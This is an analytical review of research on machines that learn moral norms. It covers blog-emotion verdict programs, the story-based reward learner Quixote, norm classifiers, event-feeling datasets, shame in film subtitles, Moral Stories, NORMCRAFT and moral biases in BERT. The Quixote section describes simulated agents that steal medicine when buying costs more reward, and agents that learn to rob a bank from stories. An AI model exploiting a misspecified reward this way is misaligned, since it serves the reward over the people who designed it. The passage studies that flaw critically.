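In *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, Rzepka and Araki (2014) summarise the rule that the group later adopted for turning a ranking of emotions into a verdict. The program accepts the crowd's judgement if more than two-thirds agree, and otherwise it avoids the action.

For example, the program's 2010 results for "has killed mother" contained 110 emotion words, including 36 for dislike, 16 for anger and 13 for shock. Komuda and colleagues count all three emotions as disapproval, which makes 65 of 110, or 59%. A verdict of "bad" requires two-thirds, or 74 words, so by this rule killing one's mother would be morally ambiguous. The true share may be higher, because their tables leave out the rarer emotions. If at least nine of the remaining 45 words were negative, the verdict would be "bad".

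Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) describe a more complicated procedure, which looks only at the three most frequent categories:

1. If the most frequent category makes up more than half of the total, the program uses that category alone.
2. Otherwise, if the two most frequent together make up more than half, it uses both.
3. If two-thirds of the result is positive, the verdict is "good", and if two-thirds is negative, it is "bad".
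4. If neither side has such a majority, the verdict is "ambiguous".
5. With fewer than three hits, the program gives no verdict.

This procedure classifies killing one's mother as bad because the top three emotions are dislike, anger and shock, and it ignores the 45 other words. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on whether rare emotions are counted.

For "telling a lie", the 2010 program found joy 12 times, dislike 11 times and sadness 10 times among 61 emotion words. Either rule classifies this as ambiguous, which is reasonable because most people condemn lying in general but excuse many lies.

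### Joy in the wrong places

Komuda and colleagues tried 100 queries in 2010 and printed the results for about twenty of them. Some look right. For "son marrying someone", 96 of 99 emotion words expressed joy or fondness. Others don't:

| Act | Most frequent emotions | Consequence found |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving somebody | Joy (12 of 37), fear (10) | Forgiveness |
| Deceiving a friend | Joy (6 of 14), fear (3) | None |
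| Killing a criminal | Joy and excitement (8 of 39 each), fear (7) | Punishment |
| Eating beef | Joy (14 of 48), excitement (8), fear (7) | Punishment |
| Eating pork | Joy (10 of 23), excitement (7) | Agreement |
| Having sex | Joy (17 of 41), fondness (16) | Punishment |

The causal endings make it likely that the joy in the example of deceiving somebody comes after the deception, but they don't show who felt it. The punishment for eating beef is harder to explain, and Komuda and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

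For "killing 3 people" the program found five emotion words, including two for anger and one for joy. Komuda and colleagues suspect that the joy word came from something like a review of a shooting game, where killing more enemies is better. A person could tell from one line of such a review that the deaths weren't real.

Small differences in how a query was spelled may also have greatly changed the program's result. The appendix lists the phrase *hito ni damasareru* twice. One entry translates it as "being deceived" and gives joy as the most frequent emotion. The other translates it as "being tricked" and gives sadness as the most frequent, at 10 of 21, with no joy listed. The two queries may have used different spellings, or one of the entries may be a copying error.

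Komuda and colleagues call many of the results promising, but they don't report how many of the 100 were right. Counting the correct results required something to compare them with.

### Seventy-two acts and seven raters

Rzepka and Araki (2012) made the comparison two years later, in *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*. They asked seven Japanese people aged 22 to 29, six men and one woman, to rate 72 acts from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical). The acts came from applied ethics textbooks, with less controversial variants added, and included kidnapping a child, stopping a war, eating a hamburger and having an abortion. Raters could also mark an act as dependent on context. An average below −2.5 counted as bad, one above +2.5 as good, and anything between as ambiguous. About 30% of the acts were ambiguous, fewer than they had expected.

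Rzepka and Araki compared the search-engine version with a new one that searched a stored collection of Japanese blogs from a service called Ameba. The stored blogs were faster to search but contained much less text, so the program found fewer sentences. To find more, they dropped the causal endings and cut each verb to its stem, much as an English program might search for "steal" to catch "stealing" and "steals" too. This doubled the number of acts for which the program found anything.

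| Text searched | Words counted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Japan | Emotions and consequences | 55.1% |
| Yahoo! Japan, only acts the blog version could also judge | Emotions and consequences | 62.5% |
| Blogs, verb stems | 145 frequent emotion expressions | 77% |
| Blogs, verb stems | Consequence lexicon | 70.3% |
| Blogs, verb stems | Full emotion dictionary | 40.7% |

Rzepka and Araki don't say what the 55.1% and 77% are percentages of. They separately report that the search-engine version had a recall of 72%, meaning it found evidence to base a verdict on for 72% of the acts. Both figures are therefore presumably shares of the acts that received a verdict. If so, the search-engine version was right about roughly 40% of all the acts (72% of 55.1%), and the blog version's 77% excludes the acts for which it found no evidence.

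Most strikingly, the full dictionary did worse on blogs than the short one. A scholar had compiled the full version from literature over decades, and it now had 1,677 expressions. Rzepka and Araki removed the old and rare ones until 145 were left. One possible cause of the difference is that written Japanese has no spaces between words, so a short entry can match part of an unrelated word. The group later deleted some Chinese characters from the lexicon because they caused problems.

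The consequence lexicon did nearly as well as the short emotion list. When one failed to produce a verdict, the other very often succeeded, so there is good reason to use both. The 7-point difference between them doesn't mean much, because each percentage would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way even if all 72 acts had received a verdict. With fewer verdicts, the margin would be wider.

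Rzepka and Araki don't say how many acts in the list were bad, so we can't tell how often a program that always answered "bad" would have been right. If 40 were bad, which is only a guess, it would have been right 56% of the time, slightly more often than the search-engine version.

Seven raters are probably enough to establish that kidnapping a child is wrong, but not enough for abortion, where the "correct" answer came from six young men and one woman. A single rater could also move an average by up to 1.4 points, enough to push an act across a cut-off. Averages also hide disagreement, since half the raters choosing +5 and half choosing −5 gives the same result as everyone choosing 0. Rzepka and Araki found few acts on which raters took opposite sides, with revenge as their example, but a larger and more varied group might have split on more. In an earlier questionnaire by Komuda and colleagues,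 which covered twelve situations and went only to young men, respondents agreed completely on about 11% of the answers.

The 77% means that when the program reached a verdict, it usually matched the average opinion of a few people in their twenties. It doesn't measure how well the program predicts what Japanese people in general think.

### Finding more or being right more often

In 2013 Komuda and colleagues reported a similar comparison with nine raters and 69 acts. They used the F-score, which combines precision, the share of verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of acts for which the program finds what it needs. The F-score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. A program with a precision of 77% and a recall of 39%, for example, would score about 0.52. The blog version scored 0.520 and the search-engine version 0.502, which is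 practically equal, although the blog version had higher precision and the search-engine version had higher recall.

Komuda and colleagues preferred precision because they had a conversational program in mind, and they thought it more natural for such a program to overlook an immoral remark than to misjudge a harmless one. That seems right for a program that only talks, but for a robot about to act on an order, failing to reach a verdict could be the more dangerous error.

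They also explained that they had given up the causal endings because, with the stored blogs, the program found consequences for only six acts. "Stealing something" produced between one and four sentences for each ending, while "drinking alcohol" produced up to 406. People blog more about drinking than about theft, and a method that learns from accounts of experience has the least data on experiences that are rare or embarrassing.

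They also tried to handle negation, since "don't like" shouldn't count as "like". Their filter threw out every sentence with a negation, and the number of correct verdicts fell significantly. The filter presumably removed many good sentences in which the negation had nothing to do with the emotion.

In their 2014 summary, Rzepka and Araki say they had confirmed their approach in 77.8% of cases, which is probably the best-known figure from this period. They don't say there whether the cases include acts without a verdict. They attribute most of the failures to missing context. For example, a simple program would condemn "killing time" because of the verb. They hoped that searching for the causes and effects of killing time would correct the mistake.

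### Pets, wars and presidents

Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, tried to make the program less crude. It still searched the Ameba blogs, now with 15 conditional forms of each verb and up to 100 snippets per form. It replaced emoticons with full stops, because Japanese bloggers often end sentences with them, and it discarded very long and very short sentences. A further tool divided each sentence into meaningful chunks before the program looked for words from the lexicons. Three restrictions then applied:

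- A word counted only if it came after the verb. Otherwise "he was unhappy for a long time, but after he married a nice girl his life changed for the better" would be evidence against marrying nice girls.
- A word didn't count if its own chunk contained a negation. This was narrower than the 2013 filter.
- If a blog entry repeated exactly the same sentence, only one copy counted.

Rzepka and Araki were most concerned about opposite verdicts, where the program says "good" and people say "bad" or the reverse. They retested 68 of the acts from their earlier work. Opposite verdicts fell from six to two, both of them new, while the F-score dropped slightly, from 0.467 to 0.445. Since they had changed the search engine, the restrictions and the lexicons together, we can't tell which change helped. A drop of four errors in 68 acts could also be partly luck.

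In part of the evaluation, a verdict earned one point if it agreed with the raters, half a point if only one side said "ambiguous", and nothing if the two were opposite. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would never give an opposite verdict, and if about 30% of the acts are ambiguous, as in 2012, it would earn about 0.65 points per act without using any blogs. Rzepka and Araki kept the limits for "ambiguous" the same in both versions when they counted opposite verdicts, so widening that category doesn't explain the drop from six to two. Still, avoiding opposite verdicts is a weak test unless the program also gives verdicts other than "ambiguous" often enough.

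They also tried a larger set of 207 acts. Two male students, both 23, invented the new acts and rated each other's, so most of the new acts had one rater. Some were variations on the examples the students had seen, such as "eating a car", and blogs are of little help in judging these. On this set the program did best when it answered "ambiguous" only if between 40% and 60% of the words were positive, instead of between a third and two-thirds.

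One of the two new errors concerned preventing conception, on which the raters and the program disagreed completely. When Rzepka and Araki read the sentences, they found that most of the bloggers were writing about how their pets had reacted to it. The program could not tell that these sentences were about animals. Six years after proposing a test for telling humans from animals, the group was still looking for a reliable way to identify who does an act and who undergoes it.

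The other error was "preventing a war". The program had found few examples, and in one of them the writer said that to prevent wars it isn't enough to tell our children that war is a misery and a tragedy. The negative words "misery" and "tragedy" come after "prevent wars" and aren't negated, so the program counted the sentence as evidence that preventing a war is bad, even though all the restrictions worked as intended. Part of the problem was that the conditional form *tame* can mean "in order to" as well as "because".

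The program produced no verdict for "killing a president" because none of the sentences it retrieved contained a word from the lexicons. Rzepka and Araki proposed searching for synonyms. That might help, but few bloggers have a personal connection to such a murder, and reactions to it are perhaps more often found in newspapers and history books.

Rzepka and Araki added "being killed" to the consequence lexicon and found that it improved the results, but it also changed what the program was measuring. Being arrested is usually a sign that other people condemn what someone did, whereas being killed is in most cases a terrible outcome rather than a punishment. It occurs in accounts of mountaineering and crossing the road as well as murder, so a program that counts it will tend to treat danger as wrongdoing.

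### Acts that deserve praise

The highest figure in the Hokkaido work, 94%, comes from a narrower task. *Praiseworthy Act Recognition Using Web-based Knowledge and Semantic Categories* (Rzepka, Matsumoto and Araki, 2016) presented a program that decides whether an act deserves a compliment. It was designed with companion robots in mind, for children, elderly people and people with depression. The program had only two possible verdicts, without the earlier option of calling an act ambiguous, so guessing would be right about half the time.

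Three judges supplied the correct answers: a woman in her fifties, a male university student and a girl at secondary school. They first labelled 119 acts that a program had generated by combining common verbs and nouns, but reached a usable majority on only 54. Being afraid of the dark was one of the acts without a usable majority. They then made up 64 acts, half praiseworthy and half not, such as passing an exam, helping someone or breaking a promise.

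On the judges' own acts, the emotion and consequence lexicons together gave the right answer for 40 of the 44 acts where the program found a match (90.9%). On the generated acts, the figure was 68.9%. The consequence lexicon alone matched just 17 of the 54 generated acts and was right on 58.8% of those, hardly better than the 57% accuracy of calling every act in the set praiseworthy.

Rzepka and colleagues raised accuracy from 90.9% to 94% by adding semantic categories from a Japanese word list, which sorts 32,600 words into groups such as "Helping / Rescuing" and "Profit / Loss". They counted which groups appeared more often in sentences about praiseworthy acts and which appeared more often in sentences about the other acts, then gave extra points to the words in those groups. The program found a match for 50 of the 64 acts and judged 47 of those correctly, which is 94% of the matched acts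 but 73% of all 64.

A more serious problem with the 94% is that the program appears to have been tested on the same acts used to set its weights. Rzepka and colleagues worked out the weights from sentences containing the acts that the judges had labelled, then tried several combinations and kept the most accurate. The result may therefore overstate how well the program would judge new acts. Words about birds, roads and bridges, and graphs and tables counted as signs that an act was not praiseworthy, and so did "Respecting / Thanking / Trusting". Words about bridges, for example, seem more likely to have occurred near the test acts by chance than to have anything to do with blame. The 90.9% doesn't depend on these weights, so it is more trustworthy, although it covers only 44 rather obvious acts.

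One comparison supports a basic assumption of the method. Rzepka and colleagues took a larger word list, which other researchers had generated statistically, and counted only the words before the act, then only the words after it. Words after the act gave 83.3% correct verdicts on the generated acts, and words before it gave 66.7%. On the judges' own acts, the figures were 63.5% and 53.7%. What people write after mentioning an act seems to be better evidence of how they regard it than what they write before, as one would expect if they are describing consequences.

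Another advantage, Rzepka and colleagues point out, is that their program can show the sentences behind a verdict and how the votes divided, which is how they discovered the pets. Someone who doubts a verdict can read the accounts and check whether they are relevant to the question. In *What People Say?*, Rzepka and Araki (2017) call their approach "web-based casuistry", after the old practice of settling moral questions by comparing them with particular cases.

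## How are norms drawn from stories and films?

Stories give a program more information than search-engine snippets did, because they tell events in order, follow the same people throughout, and often include how others respond to what those people do. Researchers have drawn norms from stories in two ways. Some use the characters' conduct as a model for the machine to learn from and follow. Others infer norms from the characters' emotions, as the Hokkaido group did with blogs.

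These approaches can give very different results when the hero does wrong. Suppose a charming thief in a film robs a bank, frightens the cashier and retires happily. A program that copies conduct will learn how to rob a bank, while one that learns from emotions may learn that robbing banks is bad, as long as it uses the cashier's emotions and not the thief's.

### Rewards for following the plot

Riedl and Harrison's Quixote, from 2016, copies how characters behave in stories. They hypothesised in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* that an AI able to understand stories could learn the values a culture holds tacitly. Riedl told the radio programme Science Friday that the first stories were "very childlike" and more like procedures, such as how to catch an aeroplane or collect a prescription.

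Quixote works in five steps:

1. People write short stories about one situation, such as a visit to the pharmacy.
2. The program groups sentences with similar meanings into events, so that "John went to the counter" and "John walked up to the till" count as the same thing. It discards sentences that fit no group, then works out which events can follow which. The result is a graph of permitted orders. (Riedl's earlier system Scheherazade supplies this part.)
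3. The program arranges the permitted sequences in a tree. Sequences that begin in the same way share a branch until they differ.
4. It matches the events in the tree with actions the agent can perform, and attaches a reward to each action that takes the agent one event further along a branch.
5. The agent tries actions, at first mostly at random, and gradually learns which ones bring the most reward.

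The tree tracks the agent's place in the story. Stories often mention people going into buildings, and if the agent got a reward every time it entered the bank, it could keep collecting rewards forever by walking in and out. With the tree, it gets the reward only when entering the bank is the next event in the story.

Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, set the reward for an event at 10 points, weighted by the share of the stories in which the event occurs. Every other action cost one point. Their agent learned by a standard method called Q-learning. For each situation s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then continues as well as it can. After each attempt it corrects the estimate:

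Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimated total reward from there. Harrison and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each correction moves the estimate halfway towards the new evidence, and γ to 1, so later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The estimates had settled after 200,000 practice runs.

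Because the most common events earn the highest reward, the reward is closer to a descriptive norm than an injunctive one. It depends on what storytellers have people do, whether or not the storytellers approve. The reward may also underrate the most basic norms. Harrison and colleagues expect writers to skip steps they consider obvious, and paying for things in shops is a very obvious step.

### Stealing the medicine

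Georgia Tech explained the purpose of Quixote using the example of a robot that has to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot could rob the pharmacy, deal politely with the pharmacist or wait in line, and it would choose robbery if only speed counted.

Harrison and colleagues built a small simulated town to test this. The agent had to bring home medicine, preferably the strong kind, which required a prescription. It could get examined at a clinic or a doctor's office (an examination failed a quarter of the time), withdraw money from the bank, and buy the medicine. It could also take things without paying. The researchers wrote the 213 training stories themselves and matched the events to actions by hand, so these were ideal conditions. The trained agent always paid. When both examinations failed, it bought the weak medicine and went home.

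They then showed people replays of two agents and asked which was more humanlike. In 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for getting home with medicine, people chose the Quixote agent 74 times and the other agent 20 times. In 91 comparisons with an agent that copied human players, they chose Quixote 14 times and the copy 42 times, and saw no difference in the rest. The human players kept trying for a prescription before doing anything else, whereas Quixote went to the bank between examinations because it was on the way. These ratings are noisy, since 12 of 33 people preferred one agent even when the two behaved identically. They also measure how human the agent seemed rather than how well it behaved.

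A more revealing test removed one event at a time from the tree, as if the program had failed to match it with any action. The agent still behaved acceptably except when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying strong medicine or buying weak medicine, in which case it stole.

Buying takes two actions, asking and paying, while stealing takes one. If an agent loses a point for every action and gets no reward for paying, it loses two points by buying and one by stealing.

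Stealing can also earn the agent more reward when the program matches an event with too many actions. In one test, the program matched "buy strong drugs" with both purchasing the drugs and picking them up. Suppose each action earns 10 points and asking first loses one. An honest purchase then earns 9 points, while theft earns 10. To prevent this, someone has to set the reward for purchasing the drugs more than one point above the reward for picking them up.

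So the agent learned only that buying earned more reward than stealing in this town, not that stealing is wrong. A person who knows that theft is wrong doesn't need a reward for each purchase, and would still know it if one shop forgot to charge.

### Learning to rob a bank

Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested what Quixote learns from a hero who does wrong. In *Learning From Stories* (a separate paper, despite the title), they trained it on 60 stories about bank robberies. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the stories about John the robber and Sally the bank teller. In one of them, John shows Sally his gun, takes the money and leaves, and is later arrested and convicted.

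The simulated bank had 97 possible actions. Harrison and Riedl first trained an agent without stories, rewarding it whenever the scenario reached an ending. The police immediately arrived and arrested John before he took anything. When they rewarded it for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with anyone. With rewards from the stories, and with events matched to actions by hand, the characters acted out a robbery like those the workers had described.

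Automatic matching, which pairs an event with an action if their wording is similar enough, was less reliable. A strict similarity threshold left only three possible plots and left out the police. There were 2,936 possible plots with a loose threshold, but John kept earning rewards for showing Sally the gun at points where this made little sense.

The stories made the agent's behavior morally worse. Without them, it had either prevented the robbery or carried it out without involving Sally. Harrison and Riedl wanted believable characters for games, so the result was a success for their purpose. But it conflicts with Georgia Tech's summary that Quixote earns rewards for acting like the protagonist (John, in these stories) and not like the antagonist.

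The stories did contain evidence that robbery is wrong, because some ended with an arrest. The Hokkaido programs would have counted the arrest as a bad consequence. Quixote treats it as another event in the plot, so it rewards reaching the arrest just as it rewards taking the money.

### A good boy and a bad boy

Someone therefore has to choose stories whose protagonists behave well, which is easier when the storytellers have already separated good conduct from bad. The American children's magazine *Highlights* has a long-running comic, *Goofus and Gallant*, about two boys. Gallant does the kind or polite thing and Goofus does the opposite. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Nahian, Harrison and Riedl (2020) used descriptions of the boys' behaviour, labelled with their names, to train classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. The researchers also tried the classifiers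 on unrelated kinds of text with little or no further training, because a classifier that worked only on the comic would have few uses.

In 2021 the same group used such a classifier to help train agents in text-based games. An agent earned one reward for progress on its task and another for actions the classifier rated as socially acceptable. This fixes a weakness of Quixote, because the classifier can mark an agent down for stealing even when no story about the task mentions paying.

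The classifier would also ignore the thief's charm and role as the hero. Given the heist film one sentence at a time, it would compare each act with what Goofus and Gallant do. It would probably classify snatching a bag as wrong, but it might do worse with a polite fraud, because Gallant is polite too. Its standard of right and wrong comes from the editors of one magazine, who decided which acts to give to each boy.

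### Who feels what after an event

A program that infers norms from emotions needs information about how events make people feel. Two large collections record this directly. For *Event2Mind*, Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) gave crowdworkers short descriptions of events and asked why the person involved might have acted that way and how that person and others would feel. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) extended the idea in *ATOMIC*, a much larger collection of if-then knowledge that also covers what usually happens before and after an event and what people are likely to want next.

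For "X steals Y's money", such an entry could list X as excited or guilty and Y as angry. Recording their feelings separately avoids a problem the blog programs never solved, because the thief's excitement no longer cancels out the victim's anger. In the heist film, the cashier's fear would count whether or not the film made much of it. But crowdworkers imagine these feelings rather than finding them reported in an account. In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) also object that work of this kind largely considers actions without the wider situation or the norms that apply to it. If X were a bailiff, for example, Y's anger would not show the same thing about whether taking the money was wrong.

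Other researchers have learned from ordinary text which events are good or bad for people. Starting in 2016, Ding and Riloff did this for English using personal blogs. They began with events that were clearly described as pleasant or unpleasant and extended those ratings to related events. Saito, Murawaki and Kurohashi (2019) used the connections between clauses in Japanese. If someone was happy because an event happened, the event was probably good for them, but if they were happy although it happened, it was probably bad. With a short list of words whose ratings are known, a program can use these connections to rate events across a large amount of text.

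The Hokkaido group had also used "because", but "although" is a useful addition. However, both methods learn only whether an event is welcome or unwelcome, and a successful bank robbery is welcome to the robber. To detect a broken rule, a program needs to look for a more specific emotion than unhappiness.

### Shame and pride at the cinema

Shame may be a good cue to norms, since people infer disapproval more strongly when they read about shame than about sadness. In *Social Norms in Cinema*, Rai, Zaveri and colleagues (2024) searched the English subtitles of 2,697 Hollywood and 2,738 Bollywood films released after 1990 for words such as "ashamed" and "proud". They preferred films to social media because posts come disproportionately from young people in Western countries and report conversations second-hand, whereas films show people, such as a boss and an employee or a father and a daughter,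 speaking to each other.

The search kept each line that contained such a word, with the lines around it. One researcher then read the results and removed phrases like "what a shame" and "proudly presents", which have nothing to do with either emotion.

They had also hoped to find passages that express shame without naming it. They gave the language model GPT-4 a hundred passages without the keywords from each industry, and it labelled 25 in total as expressing shame. Two human judges both agreed with it on only five of these, and the judges also had trouble telling shame from guilt. Rai and colleagues therefore kept to explicit mentions, so their data leave out shame that films convey only through signs such as lowered eyes and awkward silences.

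GPT-4 next turned each passage into a social expectation. The prompt told it that it was an experienced social scientist who studies Indian society, gave it two worked examples, and asked who was being shamed, of what gender, and for what reason. Rai and colleagues take the reason as the expectation. If a character feels ashamed of not returning calls after a night together, people expect one to call. The model found 10,445 reasons:

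| Films | Emotion | Passages | With a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollywood | Shame | 5,409 | 5,321 |
| Bollywood | Pride | 2,999 | 2,237 |
| Hollywood | Shame | 1,221 | 1,156 |
| Hollywood | Pride | 2,805 | 1,731 |

Pride yielded fewer reasons, partly because "I'm proud of you" is often just a way of being affectionate to one's son.

An Indian volunteer checked 100 of the Bollywood passages and an American checked 100 from Hollywood. The Indian volunteer judged 11% of the reasons wrong and another nine ambiguous, while the American judged 2% wrong and one ambiguous. So GPT-4 was less reliable on India, where the researchers most needed it to avoid an American view. The check also relied on only one person per country.

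An example passage from Rai and colleagues shows how hard the task is. A woman says that she and Alok love each other, someone calls her shameless, and she asks whether sisters don't love their brothers around here. The stated expectation is that incest is shameful. But she could equally be explaining that she loves Alok like a brother, in which case the shame attached to declaring love for a man.

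### Different countries, different shame

Characters in the Bollywood films mentioned shame about four times as often, per word of dialogue, as characters in the Hollywood ones. Rai and colleagues compared the categories of words in these shame passages with those in other dialogue from the same industry, so that general differences in style wouldn't distort the result. Shame was associated with "I", sadness and the past tense in Hollywood, and with "you", anger and the present tense in Bollywood. Hollywood characters tended to express regret, while Bollywood characters tended to rebuke someone else. The correlations are small, with none above 0.17, so these tendencies across thousands of passages are a poor guide to any one scene.

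The reasons for shame and pride differed as well. Rai and colleagues grouped the reasons for shame into 24 themes. Failing to take responsibility, poverty, causing harm and incompetence were relatively more common in Hollywood, while inappropriate sexual behaviour, departing from gender roles, disrespect and departing from family norms were more common in Bollywood. For pride, duty and doing the right thing stood out in Hollywood, and a son's achievements and one's ethnic or linguistic identity in Bollywood. The researchers considered sorting the reasons by a standard theory of values, but gave up because the same act could fall into opposite categories, as when refusing to marry is nonconformity in one society and self-direction in the other.

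GPT-4 may have contributed to some of these differences. Its prompts identified the society being studied, and one of the two examples in the Indian shame prompt concerned parents who can't marry off their daughters. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have introduced bias. They could have tested this by giving GPT-4 some of the passages with the wrong country's prompt.

In both industries, characters shamed women mostly over sexuality and men mostly over incompetence. Rai and colleagues also conclude that women receive more shame than men. This is true as a proportion. Among the passages where GPT-4 could identify a man or a woman, the share that concerned shame and not pride was:

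| Films | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood | 43% (591 of 1,367) | 51% (246 of 482) |
| Bollywood | 68% (2,690 of 3,949) | 79% (1,215 of 1,541) |

In absolute numbers, more than twice as many men as women are shamed in films, because films have more men in them. The shame and pride results are also less comparable than they look, because the researchers' prompts asked for the person being shamed but the person feeling proud. A mother who is proud of her son therefore counts as a proud woman, although the son gets the credit. One of the Bollywood examples lists a proud mother as male, perhaps because the researchers meant the son.

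The norms this method extracts from a film depend entirely on what the characters say. In a heist film, if the thief's mother tells him she is ashamed, GPT-4 will extract an expectation that people don't rob banks. If the gang leader is proud of him, it will extract the opposite expectation. The method gives both lines the same weight, although the audience knows whose opinion to respect. One of the reasons for shame extracted from Bollywood films is "giving birth to a girl child". A film might include such a line to condemn the character who speaks it, but the extracted expectation would be the same as if the film approved.

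### From a story to a rule

"Not returning calls after intimacy" is still a description of what someone did. To write a general rule from it, a program has to decide which details matter. Emelin and colleagues made this easier in 2020 with a collection of 12,000 very short stories, each with seven sentences that have fixed jobs. One is about a man called James and his dog:

| Sentence | Content |
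|---|---|
| Norm | People should keep their pets on a lead. |
| Situation | James has an energetic border collie that he takes on long walks. |
| Intention | He wants to tire her out. |
| Moral action | He walks her on the lead for an hour. |
| Its consequence | She collapses on the floor at home, exhausted. |
| Immoral action | He lets her off the lead to run around. |
| Its consequence | She jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control. |

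Both actions tire out the dog, so success can't distinguish the right one from the wrong one. Quixote's agent lacked this contrast because its stories included people who bought medicine but nobody who stole it and felt sorry.

The norms came before the stories, though. Crowdworkers chose one of three norms that Emelin and colleagues offered them and made up a story to illustrate it. Of the 130 contributors, 98.5% lived in the United States. The researchers told them to avoid words such as "steal" when describing actions, so that a program couldn't rely on vocabulary alone.

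Story endings gave a language model another shortcut. Emelin and colleagues asked it whether actions were moral, using stories chosen to contain few telltale words. It was right 79% of the time from the action alone, 88% when it also had the norm, and 99% when it had the norm, the situation and the consequence. But the consequence alone was enough for 98% to 99%, because the writers had given good deeds happy endings and bad deeds unhappy ones. Emelin and colleagues suggest that this mostly reflects reality. That seems too generous, and it is certainly not true of heist films, where a program that had learned to judge acts by their endings would approve of a thief who ends up happily at the seaside.

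In the harder task, models were given both actions James might take and had to write a norm explaining what was wrong with one of them. Human judges found 71% of the norms relevant when the model was given only the actions, and 74% when it was also given the consequences. The norms were less varied than the ones people had written and tended to be less specific. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the task hasn't changed.

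### When the character breaks the rule

Most stories don't come with an alternative version in which everyone follows the norms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, therefore trained a language model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, to infer and state the same norm from scenes in which the character follows it, breaks it or has yet to act. They had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write the scenes around 610 statements of cultural norms from 124 countries and regions.

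The instructions for scenes with a completed action include a warning that would also apply to Quixote: "The described behavior is not itself evidence of the local convention." If a guest keeps his shoes on indoors, the model should still be able to identify removing shoes as the local convention.

Zhang and colleagues had a further language model rate each generated norm against a reference norm, on a scale they converted to run from 0 to 1. They compared their trained model with the same model before training, both with and without three worked examples in its prompt:

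| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | NORMCRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New norms, scenes made in the same way | 0.660 | 0.763 | 0.828 |
| SafeWorld (questions with a cultural side) | 0.478 | 0.571 | 0.586 |
| CultureBank (advice based on online posts) | 0.463 | 0.565 | 0.597 |
| Moral Stories | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.831 |

The training helped most on scenes that resembled the training data. On the other two cultural tests it was only slightly better than three examples, and on Moral Stories it was slightly worse.

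They also gave the generated norms to a smaller language model that answered users' questions. Someone who asks about sunscreen for a trip may also need to know how people there expect visitors to dress. Two human annotators checked the answers to 50 SafeWorld questions. Without the generated norms, 51% of the answers contained the relevant norm. This rose to 73% with NORMCRAFT and 75% with the untrained model and its three examples, a difference well within the margin of error. Writing out the norm before answering clearly helps, but this check gives no evidence that the special training adds to this.

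The warning about behaviour is limited too, because the training instructions also told the model whether the character was following a norm or departing from one. The tests do the same. In 407 of the 483 SafeWorld questions, the model is asked which norm the conduct violates, and the Moral Stories test marks which action is the good one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the main SafeWorld prompt supplies this premise. NORMCRAFT did improve on the untrained model on the 76 questions without it, with 45% of the norms mentioned in an average answer matching the reference, up from 30%, but those questions don't necessarily involve anyone breaking a rule.

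A model trained this way could probably watch the thief empty the safe and state the rule against robbery, if someone had told it that he was breaking a rule. None of these experiments tested whether a model could work out from the film alone that he was breaking one, when the music and camerawork present him sympathetically.

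## What moral judgements do language models absorb from text?

A language model learns by guessing words, and the right guess often depends on what people approve of. In "When I found out he had stolen my money, I was ___", "furious" is a better guess than "grateful". During training, the model compares its guess with the word the writer used, adjusts its internal numbers to make that word more likely, and repeats this over billions of words. To guess well, it has to pick up the connection between theft and anger that the Hokkaido programs had to search for, even though nobody tells it that theft is wrong.

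Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, examined such guesses in BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words in about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. For "Stealing money is a ___ behavior", the most probable word was "criminal", at about 55%, compared with 6% for "dangerous". (These percentages are converted from the logarithms in the paper, which are presumably natural ones.) For greeting one's guests, the five most probable words included "normal", "polite" and "good".

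But almost any adjective can fill that blank. For harming strangers, BERT's top prediction was "common", at about 25%, followed by "dangerous" and "normal". For wasting money, it was "criminal", at about 33%. These predictions mix up how common an act is, how risky it is, whether it is legal and whether people condemn it, so measuring disapproval requires a narrower question.

### Closer to yes or to no

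Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues had tried yes-or-no questions two years earlier, in *The Moral Choice Machine* (2019). They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns any sentence into a list of 512 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and so, roughly, do questions and the answers that suit them. The usual measure of how similar two lists are is the cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The score for an act is a difference between two cosines:

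score = cos(question, approving answer) − cos(question, disapproving answer)

For murder, the program encodes "Should I murder people?", "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". The question is closer to the "no" answer, so the score is negative. Because the phrasing can affect the answer, the program repeats the comparison with nine other questions, including "Is it okay to…?", "Is it polite to…?" and "Is it exemplary to…?", and combines the results.

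Murder scored −0.515 and smiling scored 0.348. In a longer paper from 2020, the same scores are ten times smaller, probably because the researchers first added up the scores for the ten questions and later averaged them. If so, "no" was closer than "yes" by an average of only about 0.05 per question, even for murder. The scores also don't track how serious an act is. Harming (−0.730), slandering (−0.600) and rotting (−0.551) all scored lower than murder.

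The program's scores are also biased towards "no". Jentzsch and colleagues tested 50 verbs for things one should do and 50 for things one shouldn't. The approved verbs averaged −0.007, so counting every negative score as "wrong" would misclassify about half of them. The disapproved verbs averaged −0.369, and the researchers put the boundary between the groups at around −0.2. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, roughly 15% of the verbs still fall on the wrong side of that boundary. Setting the boundary also requires knowing the right answers for many verbs in advance.

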